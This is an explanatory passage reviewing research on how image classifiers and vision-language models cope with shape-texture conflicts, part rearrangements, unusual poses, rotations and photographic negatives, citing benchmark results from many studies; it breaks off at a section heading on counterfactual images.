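Network A gives the outline's label once and the surface's label three times, so its shape bias is 1/4, or 25%. The "dog" answer matches neither, so it is not counted. Network B recognises no more outlines than network A, but it never gives the surface's label, so its shape bias is 1/1, or 100%. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at recognising outlines or worse at recognising textures.

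In the experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The team then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had made each photograph look like a randomly chosen painting. The labels stayed the same, so a cat with fur that looked like a mosaic was still labelled "cat". Small patches were now of little use for classification. When trained and tested on the stylised images, a BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches had the right label in its top five only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the unrestricted ResNet-50.

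After this training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It also performed better than the ordinary version under almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes in contrast, but not under blur. The training carried over to normal photographs, where the network's top-five accuracy was 82.6%, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on stylised pictures.

So the network's design doesn't force it to rely on texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached the same view in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. When they trained CNNs on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

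### Do ImageNet networks prefer texture?

For several years, most researchers believed that CNNs trained on ImageNet were biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raising three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The transferred "texture" also carries colour and bits of contour. It covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture than the competing shape does. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on small icons of the categories, which may have encouraged them to match outlines.

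Independent evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture erased outside the object. An accuracy-adjusted measure of shape bias rose consistently. For ordinary networks, erasing the background raised the score about as much as stylised training had, without any change to the network. The effect of the icons is harder to judge, because the experiment in which Burgert and colleagues used written category names contained no cue-conflict images.

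They removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They divided pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, or removed the colour. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. Shuffling a 3×3 grid mainly breaks up the overall shape, and shuffling a 6×6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The vision transformers in the table divide a picture into patches and let distant patches exchange information from the first layer on.

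| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more under the fine shuffle than under smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

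The result also limits what one can infer from BagNets. Each square in the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, wider than any patch a BagNet uses. If the basic ResNet-50 only added up evidence from patches that small, shuffling the squares should have done less damage, although some of the damage may come from the false edges that shuffling creates where the squares meet.

However, shuffling does more damage than smoothing. On 800 ImageNet photographs, smoothing of nearly the same strength left about 52% of the texture by the team's measure, whereas the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This heavier damage may explain some of the larger loss under shuffling. The choice of pictures also matters, because most were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling adds block-like artefacts.

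Much of the disagreement is about what to call the evidence in a small patch. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with similar statistics throughout, and they accept a crowd of bottles as a "bottle texture". A picture of a bear filled with this texture therefore contains many small bottle shapes. If a network answers "bottle", that counts as a texture decision in the cue-conflict test, but Burgert and colleagues could reasonably call the same evidence local shape.

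The rest is the difference between preferring texture and depending on it. A network can follow texture when texture and outline disagree, and still recognise most objects when the texture is faint. Ordinary ResNet-50s fit this description, as they had a shape bias of 22% in one experiment and retained 79.5% of their accuracy after smoothing in the other. Burgert and colleagues therefore have good grounds for rejecting an inherent texture bias, but their results don't contradict the finding that networks answer "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin.

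The conflict test is a closer model of a familiar form in new material than a test that smooths away surface detail, because the form now has the surface of something else. A network that copes well with a smoothed photograph of a stone bridge may still, when shown a log bridge, label the bark instead of the bridge.

### From outline to arrangement

A high shape bias also doesn't show what the network has learned about shape. It might have learned something like a template, a stored form that it compares with the new one as a whole, or it might have learned how the parts relate, for example that a bridge's deck rests on top of its piers. Stretching the deck would spoil the match with a template without changing that relation. Lowering the deck to the foot of the piers would change the relation, even if fewer pixels moved.

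Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues compared the two kinds of change while controlling the size of the deformation in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects* (2023). The number of changed relations best predicted people's behaviour, whereas CNNs were equally sensitive to all the changes. When the team altered the training so that only relations reliably indicated the category, the networks still did not become more sensitive to relations in general. In a preprint, *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, the same researchers liken the shape that CNNs extract to a template.

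Their explanation is that people infer the solid object behind the image and interpret a changed relation between parts as a change to that object. Training a network on category labels does not particularly encourage it to do this.

There is some evidence that networks pick up information about parts and then lose it. People find an object cut at a natural joint more similar to the whole than one cut elsewhere. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* applies this comparison to the layers of VGG-16. If $d_n$ is the distance between the whole object and the naturally cut one, and $d_u$ the distance for the unnatural cut, the index is

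$$\frac{d_u-d_n}{d_u+d_n}$$

A positive index matches human perception. The index was positive in the intermediate layers but negative in the later ones, which are closer to the final label.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested arrangement more directly. They cut animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. The resulting bear keeps nearly all its local contours, but its legs no longer match its head. The change confused people but had little effect on the networks. Newer architectures and training methods intended to make networks more like the brain didn't solve the problem. Elder suggested, as reported in AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming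 categories.

Doshi and colleagues point out a weakness in the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical figure changes nothing, and the subtler disruptions can be hard to see in a black silhouette.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues built a test from pairs of animal pictures that contain the same pieces in different arrangements, so local evidence can't distinguish them. In one pair, an image generator produced 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. It generated both pictures at once, so each step had to suit both arrangements. The final set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal.

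A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. For $N$ pairs, where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ their labels, the configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers "wolf" scores 0 on the wolf–elephant pair, and random guessing would get one pair in 81 right. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise merely because a model becomes worse at recognising textures.

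An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 of 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, an image-text encoder of the same size and with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, scored 77.8%. One version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, scored 61.1%. The best models came close to the human score.

These results show that some networks now use global shape, so the older conclusion that networks do not use it no longer holds in general. The results also partly fit Elder's suggestion, since the best models had learned from something other than a fixed list of categories. But these models had usually learned from far more images as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training task.

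BagNets solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, which makes it unlikely that models succeed by inspecting the seams between pieces. Vision transformers pass information between patches by a mechanism called attention. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2 while it was running, one block of layers at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, particularly in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could draw only on those further away. Long-range connections mattered less in the vision transformer with the low score.

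Stylised training and two other methods greatly increased shape bias but improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all. Across all the models, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64. A network can evidently learn to ignore surface texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

The anagrams look like paintings, and web-trained models have probably trained on more paintings than ImageNet models have. This seems unlikely to explain their advantage, because the stylised networks trained on painted surfaces throughout and still gained little. With 72 pairs and only nine animals, small differences between models mean little, but there is a large gap between the label-trained transformer's 17 pairs and SigLIP's 56.

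### Shapes hidden in scenes

The animal in an anagram is the subject of the picture, but IllusionBench hides a shape in the layout of a scene. Trees and clearings, for instance, might together form the outline of a car. The version in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) has 6,874 images that combine 16 shapes with 11 scenes. Every local patch is evidence for the scene, and only the arrangement of patches over a large area reveals the shape.

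A conventional ResNet-50 recognised 8.71% of the shapes, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing among the 16. The same work plots the networks' internal features for the pictures as points on a plane, with similar features close together. The conventional ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with stylised training and a version of CLIP all grouped the pictures mainly by scene. Only networks whose training imitated the development of human vision formed distinct groups by shape. Such plots can distort distances, so they illustrate this difference but do not measure it.

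CLIP's features may still contain some trace of the shape even though they group the pictures by scene, since the scene occupies most of each picture and "forest" describes it correctly. With a VLM, testers can ask for the shape directly. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which reuses some of the pictures, tells the model that elements of the background form an icon. It then asks for one word from a list of six kinds of icon, including "Animal" and "Vehicle", and eleven scenes, including "Forest" and "Museum". A model that answers "Forest" has named the scene despite an explicit request for the icon.

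That wording makes the test easier in one respect, because it reveals that there is something to find. A model could pass and still fail to mention the car when asked only what the picture shows. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet* says that large VLMs struggle with hidden shapes, but it appeared in 2025, so it does not show how the chat models of late 2026 perform.

### Shape bias and new forms

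The stylised ResNet-50's resistance to noise does not establish that raising shape bias improves recognition of unfamiliar pictures generally. Burgert and colleagues cite later findings that stylised training may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape bias, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

Doshi and colleagues compared shape bias with their own anagram score as predictors across the 86 models. Shape bias correlated at 0.62 with accuracy on noisy pictures and at 0.32 with a tendency to use the object rather than the background. The anagram score correlated at 0.81 and 0.76, which makes sensitivity to arrangement the better predictor. However, the models with high anagram scores also differ from the others in their training data and methods, any of which could produce the advantage.

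People still seem to be better than networks at recognising familiar forms with the wrong texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 120,000 images of three-dimensional objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. People classified them much more accurately than the networks did. The images show shading and internal contours as well as the outline, so they give a network more information about form than the 2018 silhouettes did.

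All these tests keep, hide or scramble the object's own form. They are good evidence about how a network recognises a glass elephant, and would be for a suspension bridge built of matchsticks. They are not good evidence about a log bridge, which has the outline of a log. A network with a shape bias of 100% would be expected to answer "log", and so would one with a perfect anagram score, since the parts of the log are all in their usual places. The log is a bridge because it lies between two banks, and neither score measures an object's position relative to its surroundings.

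## Unusual viewpoints, upside-down pictures and photographic negatives

Most of the pictures in those tests show an object the right way up and from a familiar side. A photograph of a bridge from the riverbank shows its deck, piers and span. One taken from the road shows a strip of tarmac narrowing between two railings, and one taken from a boat directly below shows a dark band across the sky. These pictures have very little in common, but the correct label is still "bridge", so the change in viewpoint is a covariate shift.

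### Why a turn is harder than a shift

A convolutional network copes fairly well when an object moves sideways in the frame, and the reason lies in how its filters work. Let $x(p)$ be the brightness at position $p$, and let a filter have weights $w(u)$ over a small range of offsets $u$. Its response at $p$ is

$$(w\star x)(p)=\sum_u w(u)\,x(p+u)$$

If the whole picture moves by $t$, the new picture is $x'(p)=x(p-t)$, and substituting this gives

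$$(w\star x')(p)=(w\star x)(p-t)$$

When an object shifts by $t$ pixels, a convolutional network produces the same responses $t$ pixels further along. Many networks average each feature over all positions before they compute the final scores, so the shift hardly affects the answer. The match isn't perfect, because part of the object may leave the frame. Most networks also keep only every second response between some layers, so a shift of one pixel makes them keep responses they would otherwise have skipped.

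A filter that responds to the horizontal edge of a deck does not respond to the same edge once a rotation makes it vertical. The network needs a second filter for vertical edges, and its later layers have to treat the two alike. However, rotating a picture within its plane keeps all the information.

Turning an object in depth loses some of the information in the original view. If a bridge deck of length $L$ turns by an angle $\theta$ away from a side-on view, its apparent length is roughly $L\cos\theta$, which is half of $L$ at 60° and zero at 90°. Some surfaces disappear and others come into view. A log bridge seen end-on is a disc of wood with rings, and no rearrangement of the pixels in a side view would produce that disc. A network can learn what the end of a log looks like only from other pictures.

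### Objects rendered in every pose

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to test how well Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognised objects in unfamiliar poses. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. From common angles and distances, the network labelled 83% of the renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs, so the renders' artificial look did not prevent recognition. When the team chose each object's rotation, position and distance at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object.

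Small object size must explain some of the errors behind that figure, although the figure is often quoted as if it were about rotation alone. The random poses included objects far from the camera, and the correct answers were heavily concentrated among the near ones. Two other results isolate rotation better. Starting from poses the network had classified correctly, the team changed one angle at a time and found that a turn of only 8° to 10° could produce an error. The network also did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

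The errors were also varied, with the 30 objects receiving 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across all the poses. Two other ImageNet classifiers also failed on over 99% of the misclassified poses, which Alcorn and colleagues present as evidence of a shared weakness. However, if those classifiers also fail on about 97% of random poses, most of that overlap would occur even if their errors were unrelated.

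To reduce these errors, the team trained another network, AlexNet, on ImageNet's pictures and misclassified poses of the 30 objects. This did little to help it recognise unusual poses of other objects from the same categories, such as a different school bus on its roof.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated the exercise with 38 newer networks. They chose 17 objects that a ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy within 10° of upright, and rendered each one turned about one axis at a time. Beyond 10°, every network's accuracy fell, by between 14.5% and 45.5% and by 29.5% on average. Even the best network mistook a cannon at 90° for a harp or a guillotine.

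These losses are much smaller than in 2018, partly because the test is easier. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes and also varied their size, the losses grew to between 24.5% and 78.2%. For most networks, they could predict the combined result by multiplying two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{turned and resized}}\approx p_{\text{turned}}\times p_{\text{resized}}$$

A network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 70% of the time on resized ones would be right about 56% of the time on objects with both changes. Two moderate weaknesses can therefore combine into a severe one, and real scenes often involve several changes at once.

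Networks trained on very large image collections generally did best. The top performer was a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images by a method called Noisy Student. SWAG did not beat it, despite having more adjustable weights and training on 3.6 billion images. Abbas and Deny point out that the EfficientNet's training included artificially rotated and sheared pictures, whereas SWAG's included only crops and mirror images. Network size also mattered, since a smaller EfficientNet with the same training did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images.

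Artificial rotation has limits, because software can easily rotate a photograph but can't show the back of the object in it. The winning network was very robust when the whole picture rotated, but less so when the object turned in depth. All the networks were weakest when the object had turned 90° in depth.

The networks also differed in how they used the background. Weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright while the object rotated, presumably because they relied partly on the background to identify the object. The strongest networks did better if the background rotated too, and improved when the experimenters removed the background. For these networks, a mismatch between the orientations of the object and the background seems to have made recognition harder.

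Tests on rendered poses may exaggerate how much difficulty networks have in everyday use. Abbas and Deny also tested frames from videos filmed by people walking around ordinary objects. Accuracy was only 5.2% lower on average than on a comparable set of photographs, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. However, people seldom film objects such as chairs from underneath, so the videos may have included few of the most unusual views.

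The variety of training views matters even when the number of pictures stays the same. In experiments with pictures of cars, researchers withhold some combinations of model and viewing angle, such as a Ford Thunderbird from the side, but include every model and every angle somewhere in training. When they spread the same number of training pictures over more of the remaining combinations, convolutional networks become much better at the withheld ones, and somewhat worse at new pictures of combinations they trained on. Training separate networks to name the car and estimate the angle also gives much better results on withheld combinations than training one network to do both, although the shared network is slightly better on familiar ones. A network that has to report the angle must keep track of it, while one that only names the car can learn features that stay the same across angles.

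The extra school-bus poses may have helped so little in 2018 because the thirty objects supplied many angles but only one example per category. This gave the network little basis for separating the effects of the angle from the features peculiar to that bus.

### What people do with more time

People recognise a chair on its side with little apparent effort, but they need time to do it. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured how much time in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without backgrounds, each in 180 random orientations, and ran the Noisy Student network, the winner of the 2022 comparison, on all the images. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view the network had labelled correctly and, where one existed, a rotated view it had labelled wrongly, which gave 147 pictures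 in total.

Each picture came with two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that the network had favoured, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Twenty-four people took part. After looking at a cross, half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, to stop the brain from continuing to process the picture, and then the two labels appeared. Afterwards everyone repeated the task, viewing each picture for as long as they liked, which was two seconds on average.

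Five image classifiers, the image-text encoder SigLIP, and six VLMs received the same pictures and labels. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
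| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited time, people recognised turned objects as well as upright ones. When they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, turning the objects lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, to the level of the classifiers. People in the unlimited condition had also seen the pictures before, had the labels in front of them and saw no noise afterwards, so time may not explain the whole difference. Comparing 40 with 150 milliseconds gives cleaner evidence of the effect of time, because the procedure was otherwise identical. Accuracy on turned objects rose from 69.8% at 40 milliseconds to 88.4% at 150.

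Choosing pictures that one network misclassified biases the comparison against other networks, which tend to make the same mistakes. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on the poses that the Noisy Student network got wrong and 80.0% on those it got right. The selection therefore explains only part of the gap between people and classifiers, because people with unlimited time were almost perfect on both sets.

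Ollikka and colleagues consider several ways people might use the extra time. The brain may need longer to gather evidence from a noisy signal. It may also pass signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. According to earlier research, this happens after roughly the first 80 milliseconds, and the flickering noise would interrupt it. Or people may move their eyes across the object and use other parts of the brain, but this probably takes at least 150 milliseconds and so can't explain the early improvement. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent of these processes, since it passes the picture through its layers only once.

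Classifiers and hurried people made different errors, so the results don't support the idea that a classifier works like a person in a hurry. Measured by error consistency, the classifiers agreed with one another much more than with people given 40 milliseconds to view an image. They mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while hurried people had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on overall structure and the networks on details, though they base this on looking through examples, not on a controlled test.

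Gemini's scores show that at least one family of VLMs could match people at this task by 2024. The reason is unclear. A VLM receives both labels with the picture and can check the picture against each, which a plain classifier can't do, but the Claude models also received the labels and scored below the classifiers' average. Gemini's training data may have contained more unusual views, but outsiders can't check this.

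### Naming a turned object and reporting the turn

Recognising an upside-down chair as a chair is not the same as noticing that it is upside down. The two abilities can even pull against each other. Write $R_\theta x$ for picture $x$ rotated by $\theta$, and suppose an encoder $f$ produced exactly the same features for every rotation:

$$f(R_\theta x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

Rotation could never cause this encoder to misname anything, but nothing that received its features could work out $\theta$.

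Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested whether VLMs can report how far a photograph has been rotated. They collected photographs in which people can easily tell which way is up, rotated each counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asked the models to choose the angle from those four. Random guessing would score 0.25 on average. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 50 photographs on which they also tested people.

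| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The stronger models usually recognised when a picture was upside down, but none was reliable on sideways pictures. If a model always detected that a picture was sideways but chose the direction without using the picture, its scores for 90° and 270° would add up to 1. GPT-5's add up to exactly 1, o3's to 0.93 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.90, so these models apparently detect that a picture is on its side but not which way it was turned. GPT-4o also strongly preferred one direction when given only the two to choose from, answering "counter-clockwise" for about 85% of the pictures although only half had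 been turned that way. GPT-5 was less biased on this simpler question, which makes its poor scores on the four-way test harder to explain.

In both experiments, GPT-4o was among the models tested. It chose the right name for 84.8% of turned objects, where guessing gives 50%, but gave the right angle for only 21% of pictures turned by 270°, where guessing gives 25%. The experiments used different pictures, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that a model can often name turned objects without being able to tell how far they have been turned.

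Captions, depth maps and instructions to reason in steps did not help consistently. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise most upside-down pictures, but its accuracy on sideways pictures swung back and forth, with each gain at 90° matched by a loss at 270°.

Niu and colleagues found a workaround. They rotated each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked the model for the angle each time, subtracted the rotation they had added, and took the most common result. Suppose the picture stands at 270° and the model always answers "90°" to anything sideways. The four versions stand at 270°, 0°, 90° and 180°, and the model answers 90°, 0°, 90° and 180°. Subtracting the added rotations gives 90°, 270°, 270° and 270°, so the most common result is correct even though the model gives the same answer for both sideways positions. With this procedure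 GPT-4o reached at least 0.80 at every angle. But it takes four questions per picture and works only if the picture must be at one of a few known angles.

### Orientation in the features

A vision-language model could fail to determine an object's orientation because its image encoder discards the angle or because its language model doesn't use it. Several researchers had blamed the encoder, since encoders such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, which seldom requires exact angles. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper tested this explanation on four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (April 2026).

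For two of the models, they rotated a photograph in steps of 1° and recorded the encoder's features $v$ for each version. They then fitted two linear formulas to 80% of the versions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, so that 359° and 1° would count as neighbours:

$$\sin\theta\approx a\cdot v+a_0,\qquad \cos\theta\approx b\cdot v+b_0$$

On the remaining 20%, the formulas recovered the angle with an average error below 3° for every photograph, but the models themselves did not report it accurately when asked. When the team showed them the original picture of a dog and a rotated copy and asked for the rotation, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90°" for 149 of 180 copies, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142. The other two models accept only one picture, so the team rotated a round patch on an unrotated background. The formulas were just as accurate in this test.

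The encoder therefore keeps the angle, but the result is limited because each pair of formulas was fitted to one picture and tested on other rotations of that picture, most of which were 1° away from a version used for fitting. For LLaVA-OneVision, there were about 3.4 million features and only 144 versions to fit, so the formulas may have captured how the features of this particular dog change with rotation, whereas a VLM has to judge pictures that it has never seen at any angle. In the same study, rotating the background made the estimates for the patch nearly random, which also suggests that the formulas depend on the particular picture. Fitting them to many pictures and testing them on new ones would show whether the features contain a general signal that a language model could learn to use.

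Gopinath and colleagues do not settle why the models fail, but they offer one clue. They copied features from a version of the dog rotated by 9° into the other versions, and counted how many they had to copy before the formulas gave 9°. It took at least 540,000 features for LLaVA-OneVision and 128,000 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Information spread across so many features may be hard for a language model to pick out.

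### Predicting the turned picture

A person who sees "68" on a card can work out that it will read "89" when the card is upside down. In June 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, introduced RotOutBench, which tests whether VLMs can do this. Part of the test consists of 342 pairs of short strings made of characters that become other readable characters, or stay the same, under a half-turn. If $\rho(c)$ is what character $c$ becomes, the correct answer reverses the order and replaces each character:

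$$c_1c_2\ldots c_n\;\mapsto\;\rho(c_n)\ldots\rho(c_2)\,\rho(c_1)$$

Six of the nine models read over 90% of the strings correctly in both the original and rotated images. When they saw only the original and had to predict the rotated string, the best of the nine scored 6.14%. The rotated strings are still ordinary text, as when "68" becomes "89", so the high reading scores do not show that the models can read upside-down writing.

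The failure may also have little to do with vision, since Wang and colleagues found the same large gap when they repeated the test with typed strings instead of images. The models apparently can't apply the rule reliably to either. In one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal activity during prediction came to resemble the activity produced by reading the turned image, but the answer still tended towards the original string.

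The other, more visual part of RotOutBench has 68 pictures that show something different when turned over. The models identified 41% to 59% of the turned pictures when they could see them, but only 9% to 26% when they had to predict them from the original. When they had to choose the turned version from four candidates, they did about as well as chance. All nine models are small (those whose names give a size have at most about nine billion weights), so the results may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

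### Photographic negatives

A negative leaves every edge exactly where it was. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the response of a filter with weights $w_i$ to pixel values $x_i$ becomes

$$\sum_i w_i(1-x_i)=\sum_i w_i-\sum_i w_i x_i$$

The weights of an edge-detecting filter typically add up to about zero, so turning an image into a photographic negative reverses the sign of the filter's response without changing its size. Most networks then set negative responses to zero. A filter that responds to a dark bridge deck below a bright sky will therefore output zero for a bright deck below a dark sky. The network can still recognise the bridge if it also has the opposite filter and its later layers respond to either one.

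In 2017, many neural networks didn't recognise photographic negatives. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained small networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. The pictures were handwritten digits, German traffic signs and images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The table gives percentage accuracy.

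| | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| Digits, with shifted and mirrored copies in training | 99.3 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, shallowest network | 78.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10, deepest network | 84.0 | 47.9 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5 | 12.7 |
| Traffic signs, ten people | 98.5 | 97.3 |

Nobody told the ten people to expect negatives, but they could consult a chart of the 43 kinds of sign. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between the collections to variety of colour. CIFAR-10's birds come in many colours, so a network may learn to ignore colour to some extent, while "stop" signs look much alike. This explanation is plausible, but the collections also differ in other ways. The second row is a useful warning because adding copies left the ordinary score unchanged but cut the score on negatives by almost two thirds.

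A year later, the same team trained three CIFAR-10 networks for *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018). The first was trained only on ordinary pictures, and the second on ordinary pictures and negatives. The third was also trained on both, but with each negative labelled as the next category on the list, so the negative of a car was labelled as a bird. The three networks scored similarly on ordinary test pictures, at 79.7%, 78.3% and 75.4%, but on negatives, judged by their true labels, they scored 38.7%, 78.5% and 4.2%.

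The second network gained its accuracy on negatives with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which used negatives to test robustness, states that earlier researchers had improved scores on negatives by sacrificing performance on regular images. The second network's result qualifies that claim, although the claim does hold for a finished network that Hosseini and colleagues trained further on negatives alone in 2017.

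They also asked whether a network can apply what it learns about negatives to a category it has only seen in ordinary form. They trained networks on ordinary pictures of all ten categories and negatives of nine, then tested them on negatives of the tenth. With batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale during training, accuracy averaged 97.7% for digits and 75.8% for CIFAR-10. Without it, the scores were 0% and 15.6%, perhaps because the network had learned that a negative never belongs to the tenth category.

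These networks are small and work on pictures about 30 pixels wide, and their scores don't show how a current VLM would handle a negative. But the transfer is striking compared with two failures. Training on eight kinds of image did not prepare the networks of Geirhos and colleagues for an unfamiliar kind of noise, and training on odd poses of 30 objects did not prepare AlexNet for other objects. In the digit experiment, the network had already been trained on the transformation, and only its combination with the tenth category was new. The transformation also applied the same simple rule to every pixel of every picture, so a network could learn it from nine categories and apply it to the tenth. Turning a bus onto its roof follows no such rule, because the upright picture doesn't show the underside.

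## Familiar things with one feature changed

Rotating a photograph or reversing its brightness changes almost every pixel, but adding a fifth leg to a dog changes only a small area and leaves the rest looking ordinary. Researchers call the result a counterfactual image, meaning one that shows a familiar thing with a feature unexpectedly changed. When someone asks a VLM how many legs the dog has, the model can count the legs, or it can recognise a dog and give the usual number. Both methods give "four" for an ordinary photograph, but only counting gives "five" for the altered one.

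### When expectation outweighs the picture

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would combine a prior with the evidence in a picture $x$:

$$\frac{P(4\mid x)}{P(5\mid x)}=\frac{P(4)}{P(5)}\times\frac{p(x\mid 4)}{p(x\mid 5)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds of four legs against five. The second compares how likely the picture would be in each case. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 999 to 1 for four legs, and that the picture is 50 times as likely if the dog has five. The result is 999/50, or about 20 to 1 for four legs, a probability of about 95%, even though the correct answer is five and the picture is strong evidence for it.

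If the evidence were that weak, "four" would be a sensible answer. In a blurry photograph, an apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail or part of another dog. But a clear side view, in which people easily count five legs, should provide evidence far stronger than 999 to 1. A model that still answers "four" has either extracted too little evidence from the image or given it too little weight. Although VLMs don't carry out this calculation explicitly, much of the research tries to establish which failure occurs.

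WHOOPS!, a 2023 collection, contains 500 implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with explanations of what is odd about each. Several other tests used yes-or-no questions whose wording suggested the usual answer. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", for a picture in which the cat is smaller. If a model answers "yes", the question's wording may have influenced the answer as much as the model's knowledge of cats did.

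### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

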